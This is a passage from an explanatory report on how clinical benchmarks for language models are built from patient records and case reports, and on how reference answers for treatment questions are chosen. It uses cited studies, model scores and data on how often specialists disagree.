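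Vignettes adapted from real cases contain combinations of findings that occurred in a real patient, whereas those built from a flowchart may not. They are still tidy, because doctors had already picked out the facts that mattered. Changing the timeline to protect privacy can also change the correct answer. In the leukaemia chart, moving a relapse from five months after treatment to seven would put the patient on a different branch.

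## How are patient records and case reports turned into decision tasks?

In the top tier, the model has to find the relevant facts itself in a patient's record as it stood at one moment. To build such an item, designers select patients, remove identifying details, choose the decision point, remove anything that reveals the answer, and decide how to handle missing data. These choices determine how hard the item is, and sometimes whether anyone could answer it.

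### Selecting the patients

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built an influential early example, MIMIC-CDM, in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. They used MIMIC-IV, a database of almost 300,000 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They looked for patients who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain from one of four causes: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis.

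The team first used diagnosis codes to list possible patients. A code can refer to a minor problem during a stay for something else, so they also checked each discharge summary by hand and kept a patient only if one of the four diseases came first among the diagnoses. They excluded anyone with two of the four diseases. They also excluded patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had arrived from another hospital with the diagnosis made. The remaining 2,400 patients each had one clear answer, but the excluded patients with two diseases are presumably harder to diagnose.

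*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NPC-RubricBench, which follows patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma from first tests to follow-up. It is separate from NPCBench, which covers the same cancer. The team started with 9,153 patients at two hospitals in Guangzhou, all but 54 of them at the first, and ended with 405. They deliberately added uncommon situations, so the reported failure rates are not those a clinic would see.

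*Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes LungCURE, which includes 1,000 lung cancer patients diagnosed between 2019 and 2025. The patients came from more than ten Chinese hospitals according to the main text, but from a single department at Peking Union Medical College Hospital according to the appendix. This discrepancy affects how far the scores can be expected to hold elsewhere.

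### Removing identifying details

Removing names and addresses loses no clinical information, but dates and ages are clinically relevant. Zhang and colleagues mask names and places and convert calendar dates to time relative to the patient. This preserves intervals, such as the months between treatment and relapse that determined which branch to follow in the leukaemia flowchart. But it hides the year, and because the records go back to 2014, a model can't tell which edition of a guideline the doctors were following.

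MIMIC-IV replaces names and ages with three underscores, so the models in the 2024 study were not given patients' ages. A doctor would use age immediately, because diverticulitis is much less common at 20 than at 70.

The LungCURE team deleted names, identity numbers, addresses and any reports that patients had brought from other hospitals. Those reports can contain evidence that appears nowhere else. If the woman with colorectal cancer had her RAS test at an outside laboratory, this rule would delete the result, and her record would no longer support a reference answer that depended on it.

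Hospital records are usually restricted even after identifying details are removed. In 2024, MIMIC's terms prohibited sending its data to outside services such as OpenAI's, so Hager and colleagues could test only open models. That restriction has since loosened, and *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on MIMIC-IV records. Other hospitals still keep their records in-house. For example, *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* compares only open models because privacy rules kept the records from proprietary ones. Scores from the strongest models are therefore often missing for the tier closest to clinical practice.

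### Fixing the decision point

Zhang and colleagues divide care into six phases and choose at most one decision point per patient in each phase. Each unit is one patient at one decision point. There are 941 units, 784 from the first hospital and 157 from the second.

| Phase | Decision point | Task | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | A visit that calls for further investigation | Choose the tests | 191 |
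| Diagnosis | The first pathology report good enough for a diagnosis | Name the disease | 179 |
| Staging | After the available staging tests, before treatment | Give the T, N and M categories and the overall stage | 130 |
| Treatment | Immediately before the chosen treatment starts | Choose treatments and their order | 177 |
| Toxicity | An assessment during treatment or near its end | Identify and manage side effects | 103 |
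| Follow-up | A check on response or recurrence after treatment | Judge the state of the disease and plan surveillance | 161 |

The model receives only information that was available at or before the decision point. Sorting documents by date doesn't ensure this, because a result may carry the date the specimen was taken. Suppose a surgeon removes tissue on 3 March, and the laboratory confirms cancer on 10 March and adds the RAS result on 2 April. If all three entries are dated 3 March, a program that sorts by that date would give the April result to a model deciding on 15 March. NPC-RubricBench orders records by when the information became available.

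MIMIC-CDM has a looser time cutoff. It includes the first result of every laboratory test during the stay, plus tests from the day before admission that weren't assigned to any stay. The aim was to show the patient before treatment, but a test that doctors first ordered on the fifth day appears alongside those from the first hour. Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert (2024) acknowledge in *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* that the dataset also can't show how a patient's results changed over the stay.

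Hao and colleagues describe no cut-off date for LungCURE. They merged each patient's documents into a single file, and the material they collected included staging records and treatment plans. It is unclear how they kept these out of the models' input. The models score too low on staging for the stage to be readily visible in most files, but a mention of later treatment could still help a model choose a drug.

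### Removing what gives the answer away

Documents from before the decision point can also contain the answer. A radiology report usually lists the findings and then gives an "impression" that names the likely disease. Hager and colleagues kept only the findings and replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with underscores. The findings are still highly informative. In 791 of the 957 appendicitis cases, the radiologist wrote that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. Doctors on a ward would also have that description, so it is fair evidence, but it means the model doesn't have to interpret the scan itself.

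Hindsight is harder to remove from a record than the diagnosis itself. The history and physical examination in MIMIC-CDM come from the discharge summary, which a doctor finishes once the diagnosis is known. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* warns that summaries in an earlier version of the database may contain details that make the final diagnosis obvious even after it has been deleted.

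Bao and colleagues' system, Decision2Care, assigns a probability to every option at each step instead of writing text. On 546 MIMIC-IV admissions, it ranked the correct disease first in 71% of runs from the history alone, and in 93% after examinations, laboratory tests and scans. Symptoms are real evidence, and the system had only 12 diseases to choose from, but histories edited in hindsight may also account for part of the 71%.

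### Gaps in the record

Hager and colleagues removed patients who lacked a physical examination, laboratory tests or abdominal imaging, and Hao and colleagues removed those with incomplete data. Zhang and colleagues exclude a unit only if essential evidence is missing. They keep an incomplete record if the doctors faced the same uncertainty and specialists can still judge the answer.

Their rule suits the RAS case best. A benchmark that admitted only complete records would exclude a patient with no RAS result, so it could not use her case to test whether a model detects that the result is missing.

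Every record contains only the tests that the doctors ordered, so a model that requests other sensible tests will be told that the results are unavailable. If the model receives the whole record at once, the list of tests becomes a clue to the diagnosis. A scan of the bile ducts, for example, suggests that a doctor already suspected a problem with the gallbladder or pancreas.

### Results across six phases of care

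Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models on NPC-RubricBench and published the results in 2026. None of the models belongs to the GPT-6 generation. The main measure, decision quality, is a score from 0 to 100 for how well an answer meets criteria written for each patient. The last two columns show pooled results for all 30 models.

| Phase | Best model | Best score | Decision criteria omitted | Decision criteria answered wrongly |
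|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | GPT-5.1 | 96.7 | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-5.1 | 94.7 | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | Gemini 3.1 | 56.0 | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | 94.3 | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Toxicity | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.9 | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | GPT-5.1 | 82.0 | 30.4% | 1.0% |

All 30 models scored below their own averages on staging. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which gives zero for an omission and subtracts half a point for an error, so an error lowers the score one and a half times as much as an omission. GPT-5.1 got 29.4% of its staging criteria wrong, which accounts for about 44 of the 46 points it lost on staging, so it probably met around 70% of the criteria despite scoring 54.2.

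Even without that penalty, staging is the weakest phase, and misread images can't fully explain why. Models misread the scans in NPCBench, but here they had the radiologists' written reports and still misjudged which structures the tumour had invaded, counted nonspecific lymph nodes as cancerous and combined the T, N and M categories incorrectly.

Outside staging and diagnosis, models failed criteria mostly by leaving things out. During work-up, they usually proposed a biopsy and scans but often omitted hepatitis B screening, or hearing and dental checks before radiotherapy. These omissions depend heavily on how the question is worded. The main version of each prompt states the task, such as determining the stage. When the team asked only for the patient's current status and the next step, using the same record and criteria, decision quality fell for every model, by a median of 10.5 points.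 In work-up, it fell in 88% of comparisons.

A broad question can have a reasonable answer that doesn't cover every criterion, so the fall is not purely a loss of quality. But doctors also have to recognise when to stage a tumour or check a patient's hearing, and a prompt that names the task doesn't test this. A more detailed, checklist-like prompt raised decision quality by a median of 2.2 points, but it also led 28 of the 30 models to make more claims that the record did not support.

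### Treatment with and without the stage

LungCURE has three tasks, which separate staging from treatment. In the first, the model stages the cancer. In the second, it receives the correct stage and recommends treatment. In the third, it recommends treatment from the record alone. Hao and colleagues propose that the difference between results on the second and third tasks shows how much the model's staging errors affect its treatment recommendations.

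These scores, published in April 2026, are for Chinese records supplied as images. A stage counts as correct only if T, N and M are all correct. For the treatment columns, an LLM judge scored how closely the recommended drugs matched a reference plan. Clinicians wrote the reference plans from the guidelines instead of using the treating doctor's choice as the answer.

| Model | Stage correct | Drug match, stage given | Drug match, stage not given |
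|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.5% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.0% | 38.6% | 36.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | 38.5% | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.5% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 25.4% | 32.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.1% | 20.9% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4 | 1.0% | 65.5% | 47.8% |

Four of the seven models did better without the stage, and Llama 4 Maverick's score nearly doubled. Correct information shouldn't hurt scores that much, so the more likely cause is that each task used a separate random sample of patients, and the last two columns therefore cover different people. The samples are also small. Most of the staging scores are multiples of 1/96, which suggests 96 patients and a 95% interval of about 51% to 71% for Qwen's 61.5%. Grok's 1.0% seems to reflect a problem with reading images, since it scored 41.5% when software had first converted the pages to text.

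Lu and colleagues allowed a fairer comparison in October 2026, when they ran small open models on all 1,000 patients. Qwen3-8B on its own staged 2.3% of the Chinese records correctly, but its treatment plans scored 54.5 out of 100 when it was given the correct stage and 53.4 when it wasn't. Either the model made little use of the stage or its plans depended mostly on other facts, such as the tumour's mutations.

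MedDEx, their system in which a program follows the guideline, does use the stage to choose a branch. With the same model, it staged 30.3% of records correctly, and its plans scored 60.9 with the reference stage and 53.9 with its own. On English versions of the records, the scores were 62.5 and 55.8. Using its own stages lowered the score by only about seven points, although about 70% of them were wrong, so many staging errors evidently leave the treatment unchanged. For example, if the cancer has spread to several distant organs, confusing T1 with T2 still leaves the patient in stage IV.

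### How much tidying helps the model

A full record contains hundreds of results, most of them normal or irrelevant, and lacks some that matter. Designers who clean up the record make the item easier to answer and score, but they also do part of the doctor's work for the model. Hager and colleagues measured the effect of this by presenting the same 2,400 patients in two ways. In one version, the model received the history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans. In the other, it received all the relevant information at once.

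| Model, 2024 | Had to request information | Received it all at once |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| WizardLM | 53.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 45.5% | 58.8% |

Supplying the information directly raised scores by 11 to 13 points. Supplying only part of it helped even more in some cases. Llama 2 Chat's recognition rate for pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher when it was given only the history and laboratory results, without the examination and scans. Its rate for cholecystitis rose 18.5 points when it was given only the history and radiology reports. The best selection depended on the disease, so choosing it would have required already suspecting the diagnosis.

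Four doctors who received all the information for 80 of the patients averaged 89%, compared with 73% for the best model, according to *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, an essay by a member of the team. The essay also announced a public leaderboard for later models. The 2024 scores are now history. In November 2026, Bao and colleagues published results for newer models that had to request their own information on MIMIC-IV admissions with the same four diseases:

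| Disease | Patients | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Cholecystitis | 129 | 81.2% | 85.7% | 91.0% |
| Diverticulitis | 54 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 95.6% |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | 94.2% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| All four, weighted by patients | 383 | 91% | 94% | 96% |

The patients and the software around the models differ from those of 2024, but a rise from 55% to 96% is too large for these differences to be the main reason. Accuracy on appendicitis now has little room left to improve. Across all 12 diseases in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 91.7%. In earlier work, four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions from the benchmark that supplied most of these cases.

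The task is still narrower than emergency medicine, because every patient has one of 12 diseases and the models worked from findings that a doctor had already gathered and written down. Claude's accuracy was only 53% on the 21 patients with pneumonia and 40% on the seven with bleeding around the brain.

### Published cases as an open source

Case reports avoid the privacy problem. Doctors write them for journals, usually about one patient, and anyone can read the open-access ones. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* used them to test GPT-4o and Gemini because commercial models generally couldn't process private clinical notes.

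Case reports don't represent typical patients, however. A journal has little reason to print an ordinary case of appendicitis that went well, so reports over-represent rare diseases, odd complications and treatments that worked unexpectedly. Like exam cases, they are written by people who already know the outcome. Because the reports are public, a model may have been trained on the case and its answer.

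In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of contamination by testing models on cases published at different times. GPT-5's accuracy was 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases published after its training data ended. Some of that drop could come from the model lacking new medical knowledge rather than having memorised older cases, and the comparison can't separate the two.

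To remedy this, the team plans to replace the test every January and July with a completely new set built from the previous six months of case reports, at an estimated cost of $53,500. The first set uses reports from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 turned each report into three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions follow the patient from arrival to later care and introduce new findings along the way. Another copy of o3 criticised the drafts, and 239 physicians then reviewed the questions that passed an automatic check. The finished set has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions.

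A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question correctly. The highest score among 26 models was 35.7%, with o3 and GPT-5 at the top. Cases average 4.7 questions, so a model with independent errors would reach 35.7% by answering about 80% of individual questions correctly. On a sample of 100 cases, senior physicians outscored every model, and o3 and GPT-5 were the only models to outscore less senior physicians, by a narrow margin. Because o3 also wrote the questions, its place at the top deserves some caution.

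These scores describe models from 2025. A model released in late 2026 may have trained on reports from early 2025, so testing it would require newer reports. The team also published scores for nine models on reports from July and August 2025, and presents the small changes as evidence that the test is stable. Every model scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher on the July reports than on the first set, and 1.2 to 1.4 points lower on the August reports, whether it had started at 9% or 35%. New samples of patients would normally move nine models by different amounts, so this uniformity needs an explanation before the figures can count as evidence of stability.

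To check for selection bias, clinicians labelled each case as rare or common. Accuracy differed between the two groups by less than five points for most models, and GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the rare cases. This suggests that rare diseases didn't skew the results much, but it provides little evidence about how the models would perform on ordinary patients. Journals typically publish a case of a common disease because something about the patient was unusual, so both groups are atypical.

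### Cases beyond the guidelines

Unusual patients are useful for testing how models handle cases that guidelines don't cover. For these patients, doctors in fields such as surgery and oncology sometimes look for a published precedent. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OGCaReBench, a benchmark that tests models on such cases.

The case-report tasks started from a pool of 53,617 open-access reports. Excluding reports from 2022 or earlier and those with more than three citations left 28,219, of which 1,500 were drawn at random. The citation limit was used because a much-cited case may already be reflected in a guideline. GPT-5.2 then identified what made each sampled report worth publishing, such as a new test that settled a diagnosis after all the standard ones had failed. Each question gives the patient's course up to that step, explains why the usual options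 are unavailable, and asks what to do next. The reference answer is the step the doctors took.

Claude 4 Opus altered each case so that a model that had memorised the published report would be less likely to recognise it. It changed the patient's age or ethnicity, replaced medical terms with synonyms and added unrelated illnesses, while keeping the answer the same. Contamination could still affect the results, because the unusual step is the same as in the published report. Eight physicians rated the altered questions, and the team kept the 639 that scored at least 4 out of 5 for realism and correctness of the answer.

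GPT-5.2 did best without outside help, answering 56% of the questions correctly, while specialised medical models reached at most 42%. When the models could consult retrieved case reports, GPT-5.2 rose to 82%. The collection they searched includes the reports the questions were based on, so a search could return nearly the same patient along with the answer. The 82% therefore applies when a close precedent exists, which a doctor with a truly new case would not have.

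Only 12 of the 639 questions come from oncology, and LiveClin has at most 20 cases for each of its 72 disease groups, so neither set could serve as the top tier for one disease. A designer could, however, apply the same methods to every recent report on that disease. The reference answer is a harder problem because it records what one team did for one patient, and doctors are less likely to publish an unusual treatment that failed. Where no guideline applies, a model that recommends something else may be wrong, or may have found another reasonable option that nobody tried.

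## What counts as the right answer to a treatment question?

Suppose a doctor removes a small cancer from a woman's colon through an endoscope. The pathologist reports a T1 tumour, which has grown 1.5 millimetres into the layer beneath the bowel's lining, with a clear margin and no other warning sign. A benchmark includes the question of whether she now needs an operation to remove that stretch of bowel and the nearby lymph nodes. The Japanese guideline advises surgery because the tumour grew deeper than one millimetre, while the main American and European guidelines allow follow-up alone. Her own doctor may have decided against surgery because she has a weak heart. Five years later she may be well. Specialists on a panel, given the same report, might disagree with each other.

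A benchmark could take its reference answer from a guideline, the treating doctor's decision, the patient's outcome or an expert panel. These sources can contradict one another, so a model's score can depend on which one the benchmark uses as well as on the model's advice.

### The guideline's answer

A guideline is the easiest answer key to defend because it draws on published evidence instead of one doctor's experience, anyone can look it up, and it gives the same answer for every patient who meets its conditions. But its recommendations also reflect a committee's judgement about how much risk to accept, and using them as the answer key treats that judgement as fact.

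Tanino, Yamashita and colleagues applied three guidelines to 560 patients treated at Hiroshima University Hospital between 1992 and 2017 (*Comparative prediction of lymph node metastasis in pT1 colorectal cancer*, 2024). They counted a patient as high-risk, and so a candidate for surgery, if the tumour had any of a guideline's risk factors. The cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 45 patients (8%).

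| Guideline | High-risk patients | With spread | Without spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (JSCCR) | 461 (82%) | 45 | 416 |
| American (NCCN) | 291 (52%) | 44 | 247 |
| European (ESMO) | 303 (54%) | 44 | 259 |

At least 170 of the 560 patients (30%) would have opposite reference answers under the Japanese and American guidelines. The Japanese guideline recommends surgery for one more patient whose cancer has spread and 169 more whose cancer has not. *Guideline adherence in surgical decisions for T1 colorectal cancer after endoscopic resection* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a death rate of 1.5% to 2.0% for this kind of surgery, so those 169 operations might cause about three deaths. Whether to accept that risk depends on values as well as evidence, and a model can't determine the answer from a pathology report.

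Models' answers tend to follow US guidelines over those from elsewhere. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 vignettes for *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*. In each, a US guideline disagrees with one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe about brain or spine imaging. In suspected stroke, for example, US protocols start with a CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour early MRI. The team tested o3, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large in March and April 2025, and later added MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model released in January 2026. The table shows how many of the 30 answers followed the guideline in question.

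| Model | US advice, no guideline named | The same, in French | Non-US guideline, named in the prompt | Non-US guideline, full text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27 | 26 | 11 | 27 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27 | 25 | 9 | 26 |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 24 | 9 | 24 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 19 | 18 | 1 | not tested |

o3's answers in the first column would score 90% with a US answer key but at most 10% with the other country's. Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese, so the preference for US guidelines probably comes from the medical literature that all these models learned from. MedGemma had the same preference, but 11 of its 30 English answers followed neither guideline. Newer models may have a weaker preference.

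A benchmark can make such questions fair by stating the country, the issuing body and the edition in the prompt, as AusClinBench does for Australian rules. The table shows that models often don't follow a guideline even when the prompt names it, but it is then fair to mark a wrong answer against them. Designers can also record which guidelines support each answer in the key. In NPCBench, separate scores for questions whose keyed answer has only Chinese or only American guideline support would show whether a model favors one country's guideline. A stricter test would present the same vignette twice, under two named guidelines, and give credit only if the model answers both correctly.

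### What the treating doctor did

Nearly every patient record contains a treatment decision, so an answer key based on these decisions takes little work to obtain, and it exists even where no guideline applies. The doctor also examined the patient and may have known things that nobody wrote down, such as how the patient felt about surgery. But some recorded decisions result from oversights, shortages or refusals, and there is usually no label to tell them apart.

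Zeng and colleagues measured how far such decisions depart from a guideline. They collected pathology reports from 202 patients at three Chinese hospitals who had a T1 colorectal cancer removed through an endoscope between 2020 and 2024. The question was whether each patient needed further surgery. Two reports served as worked examples in the prompt, and the other 200 formed the test.

The care patients received followed the guideline in 72.5% of cases. The rate was 81.6% (71 of 87 patients) when the guideline advised against further surgery and 65.5% (74 of 113) when it advised surgery. About 39 patients therefore went without an operation that the guideline recommended, and 16 had one that it did not.

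The team then gave the reports to 29 clinicians and two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and completed the evaluations on 20 May 2025. Both models' answers agreed with the guideline significantly more often than those of the clinicians as a group, and the two models did not differ significantly from each other. The models had an advantage because their prompts were designed around the guideline and included two solved cases.

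If the benchmark had used the treatment each patient received as the correct answer, a model that followed the guideline perfectly would have scored only 72.5%. The other 27.5% isn't the doctors' error rate. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some patients refuse surgery, can't afford it or are too anxious to go through with it, and a pathology report doesn't record these reasons.

### A wrong answer that follows the guideline

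For the second track of ODBB, Zhang and colleagues took 419 published case reports of metastatic or recurrent colorectal cancer, most from 2020 or later, and asked models to recommend a drug regimen. The reference answer is the regimen that the treating doctors gave the patient.

Suppose one report describes a patient like the woman in the RAS example, whose first chemotherapy has stopped working and whose tumour has no RAS mutation. Her doctors tried an experimental combination, it worked, and they published the case. A model that recommends a standard second treatment, such as different chemotherapy with panitumumab, would be marked wrong even though it followed the guideline. A model would also fail the strict comparison of drug names if it named capecitabine when the doctors gave fluorouracil, or the reverse, although the two drugs belong to the same class.

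In May 2026, GLM-5.1 matched the regimen most often, in 33.8% of cases, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 28.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came last at 19.7%. All nine models failed the same 278 items (66%). Zhang and colleagues state that a failure here means only that the model didn't reproduce the doctors' decision. Their headline result still combines both tracks, reporting that 42% of all 2,005 items went unsolved by every model. For the guideline items alone, the figure is 36%.

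They also suggest that a model ranking higher on the case reports than on the guideline items may share an expert's ability to depart from a guideline when a patient needs it. That is possible, but the case-report track can't distinguish good judgement from memory of the published report, and it rewards a model for matching a doctor's unusual choice whether or not that choice was wise.

### Auditing the answer key

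Zhang and colleagues had two oncologists audit the reference answers for 80 of the 845 items that all nine models had failed. The sample was chosen to include many of the types of item that a reviewer might question. The oncologists worked separately, without seeing any model's answers, and judged whether each reference answer was clinically correct and whether they could find it in the NCCN guideline.

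Both reviewers could trace the answer to the guideline for 76 of the 80 items (95%). Both judged the answer wrong for two items (2.5%, 95% interval 0.7% to 8.7%), and at least one judged it wrong for three. Wrong answers in the key therefore probably explain few of the failures on guideline items.

The audit provides almost no evidence about the case reports, which make up a third of the items that no model solved but only three of the 80 in the sample. The paper reports that these three did markedly worse on both questions.

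The method also has a weakness. The reviewers saw the reference answer and judged whether it was acceptable, and they could call it "arguable" without calling it wrong. An oncologist may accept a regimen she would never have chosen herself. To find out whether an item has only one right answer, the team would have needed reviewers to write their own answers before seeing the reference answer.

### How the patient fared

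Patients care about living longer and feeling better, whatever the guideline recommends, and outcomes can show that a guideline is wrong. But judging individual treatment decisions by their outcomes can produce absurd results, because a precaution counts as wrong whenever the danger turns out to have been absent. If patients in the Hiroshima data are said to have needed surgery only when their cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the Japanese guideline is right for 26% of them, the European for 54% and the American for 56%. A model that advised against surgery for everyone would score 92% and miss all 45 patients whose cancer had spread.

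Lymph nodes can be checked under a microscope after surgery or, as Tanino and colleagues did for patients who had no operation, through five years of scans, but no one can observe whether a patient would have survived under a different treatment. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) deals with this problem in intensive care, where the records contain outcomes only for the treatment each patient received. The study used two statistical methods to estimate how patients would have fared under a model's recommendations, and its system did better by both methods than an estimate of the clinicians' policy. Such estimates can be used to compare two policies across many patients if their assumptions hold, but they can't determine the right treatment for any one patient.

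Comparing patients who had different treatments is also misleading, because doctors choose treatments to suit the patient. If surgeons operate mainly on fit patients, those patients will live longer even if the operation does nothing. This is called confounding by indication. Soff, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, describe a partial remedy that uses differences between hospitals. Some hospitals prefer chemotherapy for patients whom others would leave untreated, so researchers can compare the hospitals as if chance had assigned the treatment. This works only if a hospital's preference affects survival solely through the treatment, so it fails if hospitals that favour chemotherapy also have better surgeons.

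Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that researchers running them must still choose between measures they can clearly attribute to the model and measures that matter more, such as deaths, which many other factors also affect. Outcome data are therefore more useful for deciding which guideline recommendations to include in a benchmark than for marking individual answers.

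### What a panel agrees

A panel can decide cases that no guideline covers and can correct one doctor's mistake. In *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations*, a hospital's tumour board (specialists from several fields who meet regularly) discussed 216 patients whose surgeons had already proposed a plan. The board added to the plan for 38% of the patients and replaced it for 25%. Surgeons and board nearly always agreed on whether to aim for a cure (kappa 0.89), so a question about the aim of treatment has a much firmer answer than one about the details.

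The agreed answer can hide how divided the panel was. In the RAS vignette, the woman's liver metastases are given as inoperable, but in practice surgeons have to judge whether they can remove them. Bond, Kuiper and colleagues (2023), in *Intersurgeon Variability in Local Treatment Planning*, studied a Dutch panel that made this judgement for 494 patients whose metastases were inoperable at first. Three surgeons voted on each scan, two more joined if the first three disagreed, and the chair settled any remaining tie. The surgeons disagreed in half of the 1,149 evaluations.

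The panel eventually judged 324 patients operable, and its surgeons disagreed about which operation to perform in 249 of them (77%). For 38 of those patients, the chair wrote a plan that none of the surgeons had proposed. A benchmark built from this panel would present each final plan as the experts' consensus. The patients' own surgeons followed the panel's technical plan in only 40% of cases.

A panel whose members agree on a treatment may still disagree with other panels. In *The sarcoma ring trial* (Roohani, Handtke and colleagues, 2025), the tumour boards of 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria each discussed the same five patients with soft tissue sarcoma. The boards rated their internal consensus at 9.5 out of 10 on average, but the most popular plan for a patient typically had the support of only a third of the centres (median 33.3%). Ignoring whether patients had drugs or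 radiation before or after surgery, and whether they also had heat treatment, raised the median to 47.6%.

### The highest meaningful score

Disagreement among specialists limits how well any model can score against a single reference answer, and the limit varies by question. Soff and colleagues asked certified colorectal cancer centres, nearly all in Germany, which chemotherapy they would give after surgery in seven cases, and 107 responded. Fluoropyrimidines are an older type of chemotherapy drug that doctors can give alone or with oxaliplatin.

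| Patient | German guideline | Most common answer | Share of centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage III colon cancer, aged 81 | Evidence insufficient over 75 | Fluoropyrimidine alone | 80% |
| Stage II colon cancer, T3 | Chemotherapy optional | No chemotherapy | 81% |
| Stage II colon cancer, T4a | Consider chemotherapy | Oxaliplatin combination | 39% |
| Rectal cancer, stage I after radiation and chemotherapy | No recommendation either way | Fluoropyrimidine alone | 42% |
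| Rectal cancer, stage III after short radiotherapy | No recommendation either way | Oxaliplatin combination | 76% |
| Rectal cancer, stage I from the start | No chemotherapy | No chemotherapy | 98% |
| Stage III colon cancer, aged 60 | Oxaliplatin combination | Oxaliplatin combination | 94% |

For the T4a patient, another 33% of centres would give no chemotherapy and 28% would give a fluoropyrimidine alone. The centres nearly all agree where the guideline makes a firm recommendation.

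Suppose a benchmark takes its key from whichever centre treated each patient, and nothing in the record reveals that centre's habits. The best a model can do is give the most common answer every time. If *p<sub>jk</sub>* is the share of centres that would choose treatment *k* for patient *j*, and there are *M* patients, then

$$\text{highest expected score} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_k p_{jk}$$

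This comes to 64% for the five patients in the table without a firm recommendation and 96% for the other two. A model that scored 90% on many patients like the first five would probably be picking up local habits or clues in the records, since better medical judgement couldn't raise its score that high.

A second tumour board would usually score below this maximum, because it would give its own preference instead of the most common one. The chance that two randomly chosen centres agree on the T4a patient is 0.39² + 0.33² + 0.28², or about 34%. If the key is the majority view of all the centres, a model can reach 100%, but an average centre would score 64% on the five open cases. A model that scored higher than 64% would be good at predicting majority opinion, but its answers may or may not be better for patients.

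These figures come from cases that Soff and colleagues chose because the evidence was weak, and in about two-thirds of centres one person answered for the board. Specialists probably disagree less about ordinary patients. *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced* (Gouliaev, Szejniuk and colleagues, 2025) follows up an earlier Danish study in which lung cancer teams disagreed about the stage or the aim of treatment in 16 of 60 invented cases (27%).

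The limit can also vary within one disease. Kler, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Decision making and outcomes in colorectal cancer and frailty*, gave 20 British teams two frail 75-year-old men with the same history. When the cancer was in the caecum, at the start of the large bowel, 75% of teams chose to remove the cancer. When it was in the rectum, no more than 20% chose any one option. Without similar data for ODBB's case reports, nobody knows how far GLM-5.1's 33.8% is from the best achievable score.

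### Disagreement from missing facts

Some disagreements disappear once everyone has the same information, and a benchmark designer should remove those before concluding that a question has several answers. Gouliaev and colleagues brought 52 specialists together to discuss 15 of the most disputed Danish cases, with one set of specialists presenting the scans. The regional teams then agreed on the stage in ten cases, up from three, but on the treatment in only five. In three of the remaining disputes, the case didn't include the patient's performance status, a rating of general fitness that helps doctors decide whether to attempt a cure.

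A single test result can greatly increase agreement between oncologists. In *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations*, Italian and American oncologists decided whether the same patients with early breast cancer should have chemotherapy. On average, pairs of oncologists disagreed on 27% of the patients before seeing the result of a genomic test on the tumour, and on 7% afterwards. If a benchmark left out that result and used one oncologist's decision as the answer key, many of the apparent errors would come from the missing test.

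### Accepting several answers

When specialists who have all the facts still disagree, grading against a single answer key will mark some good plans as wrong. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* compared the model's plans for 242 gynaecological cancer cases with those of a tumour board. Agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.26 according to one rater and 0.33 according to the other. Yet the raters, who did not know which plans were the model's, gave them average quality scores of about 89% and 90%, against 94% and 93% for the board's. Some of the mismatch came from the model's inconsistency, since its recommendations were fully the same when repeated in only 37% of cases.

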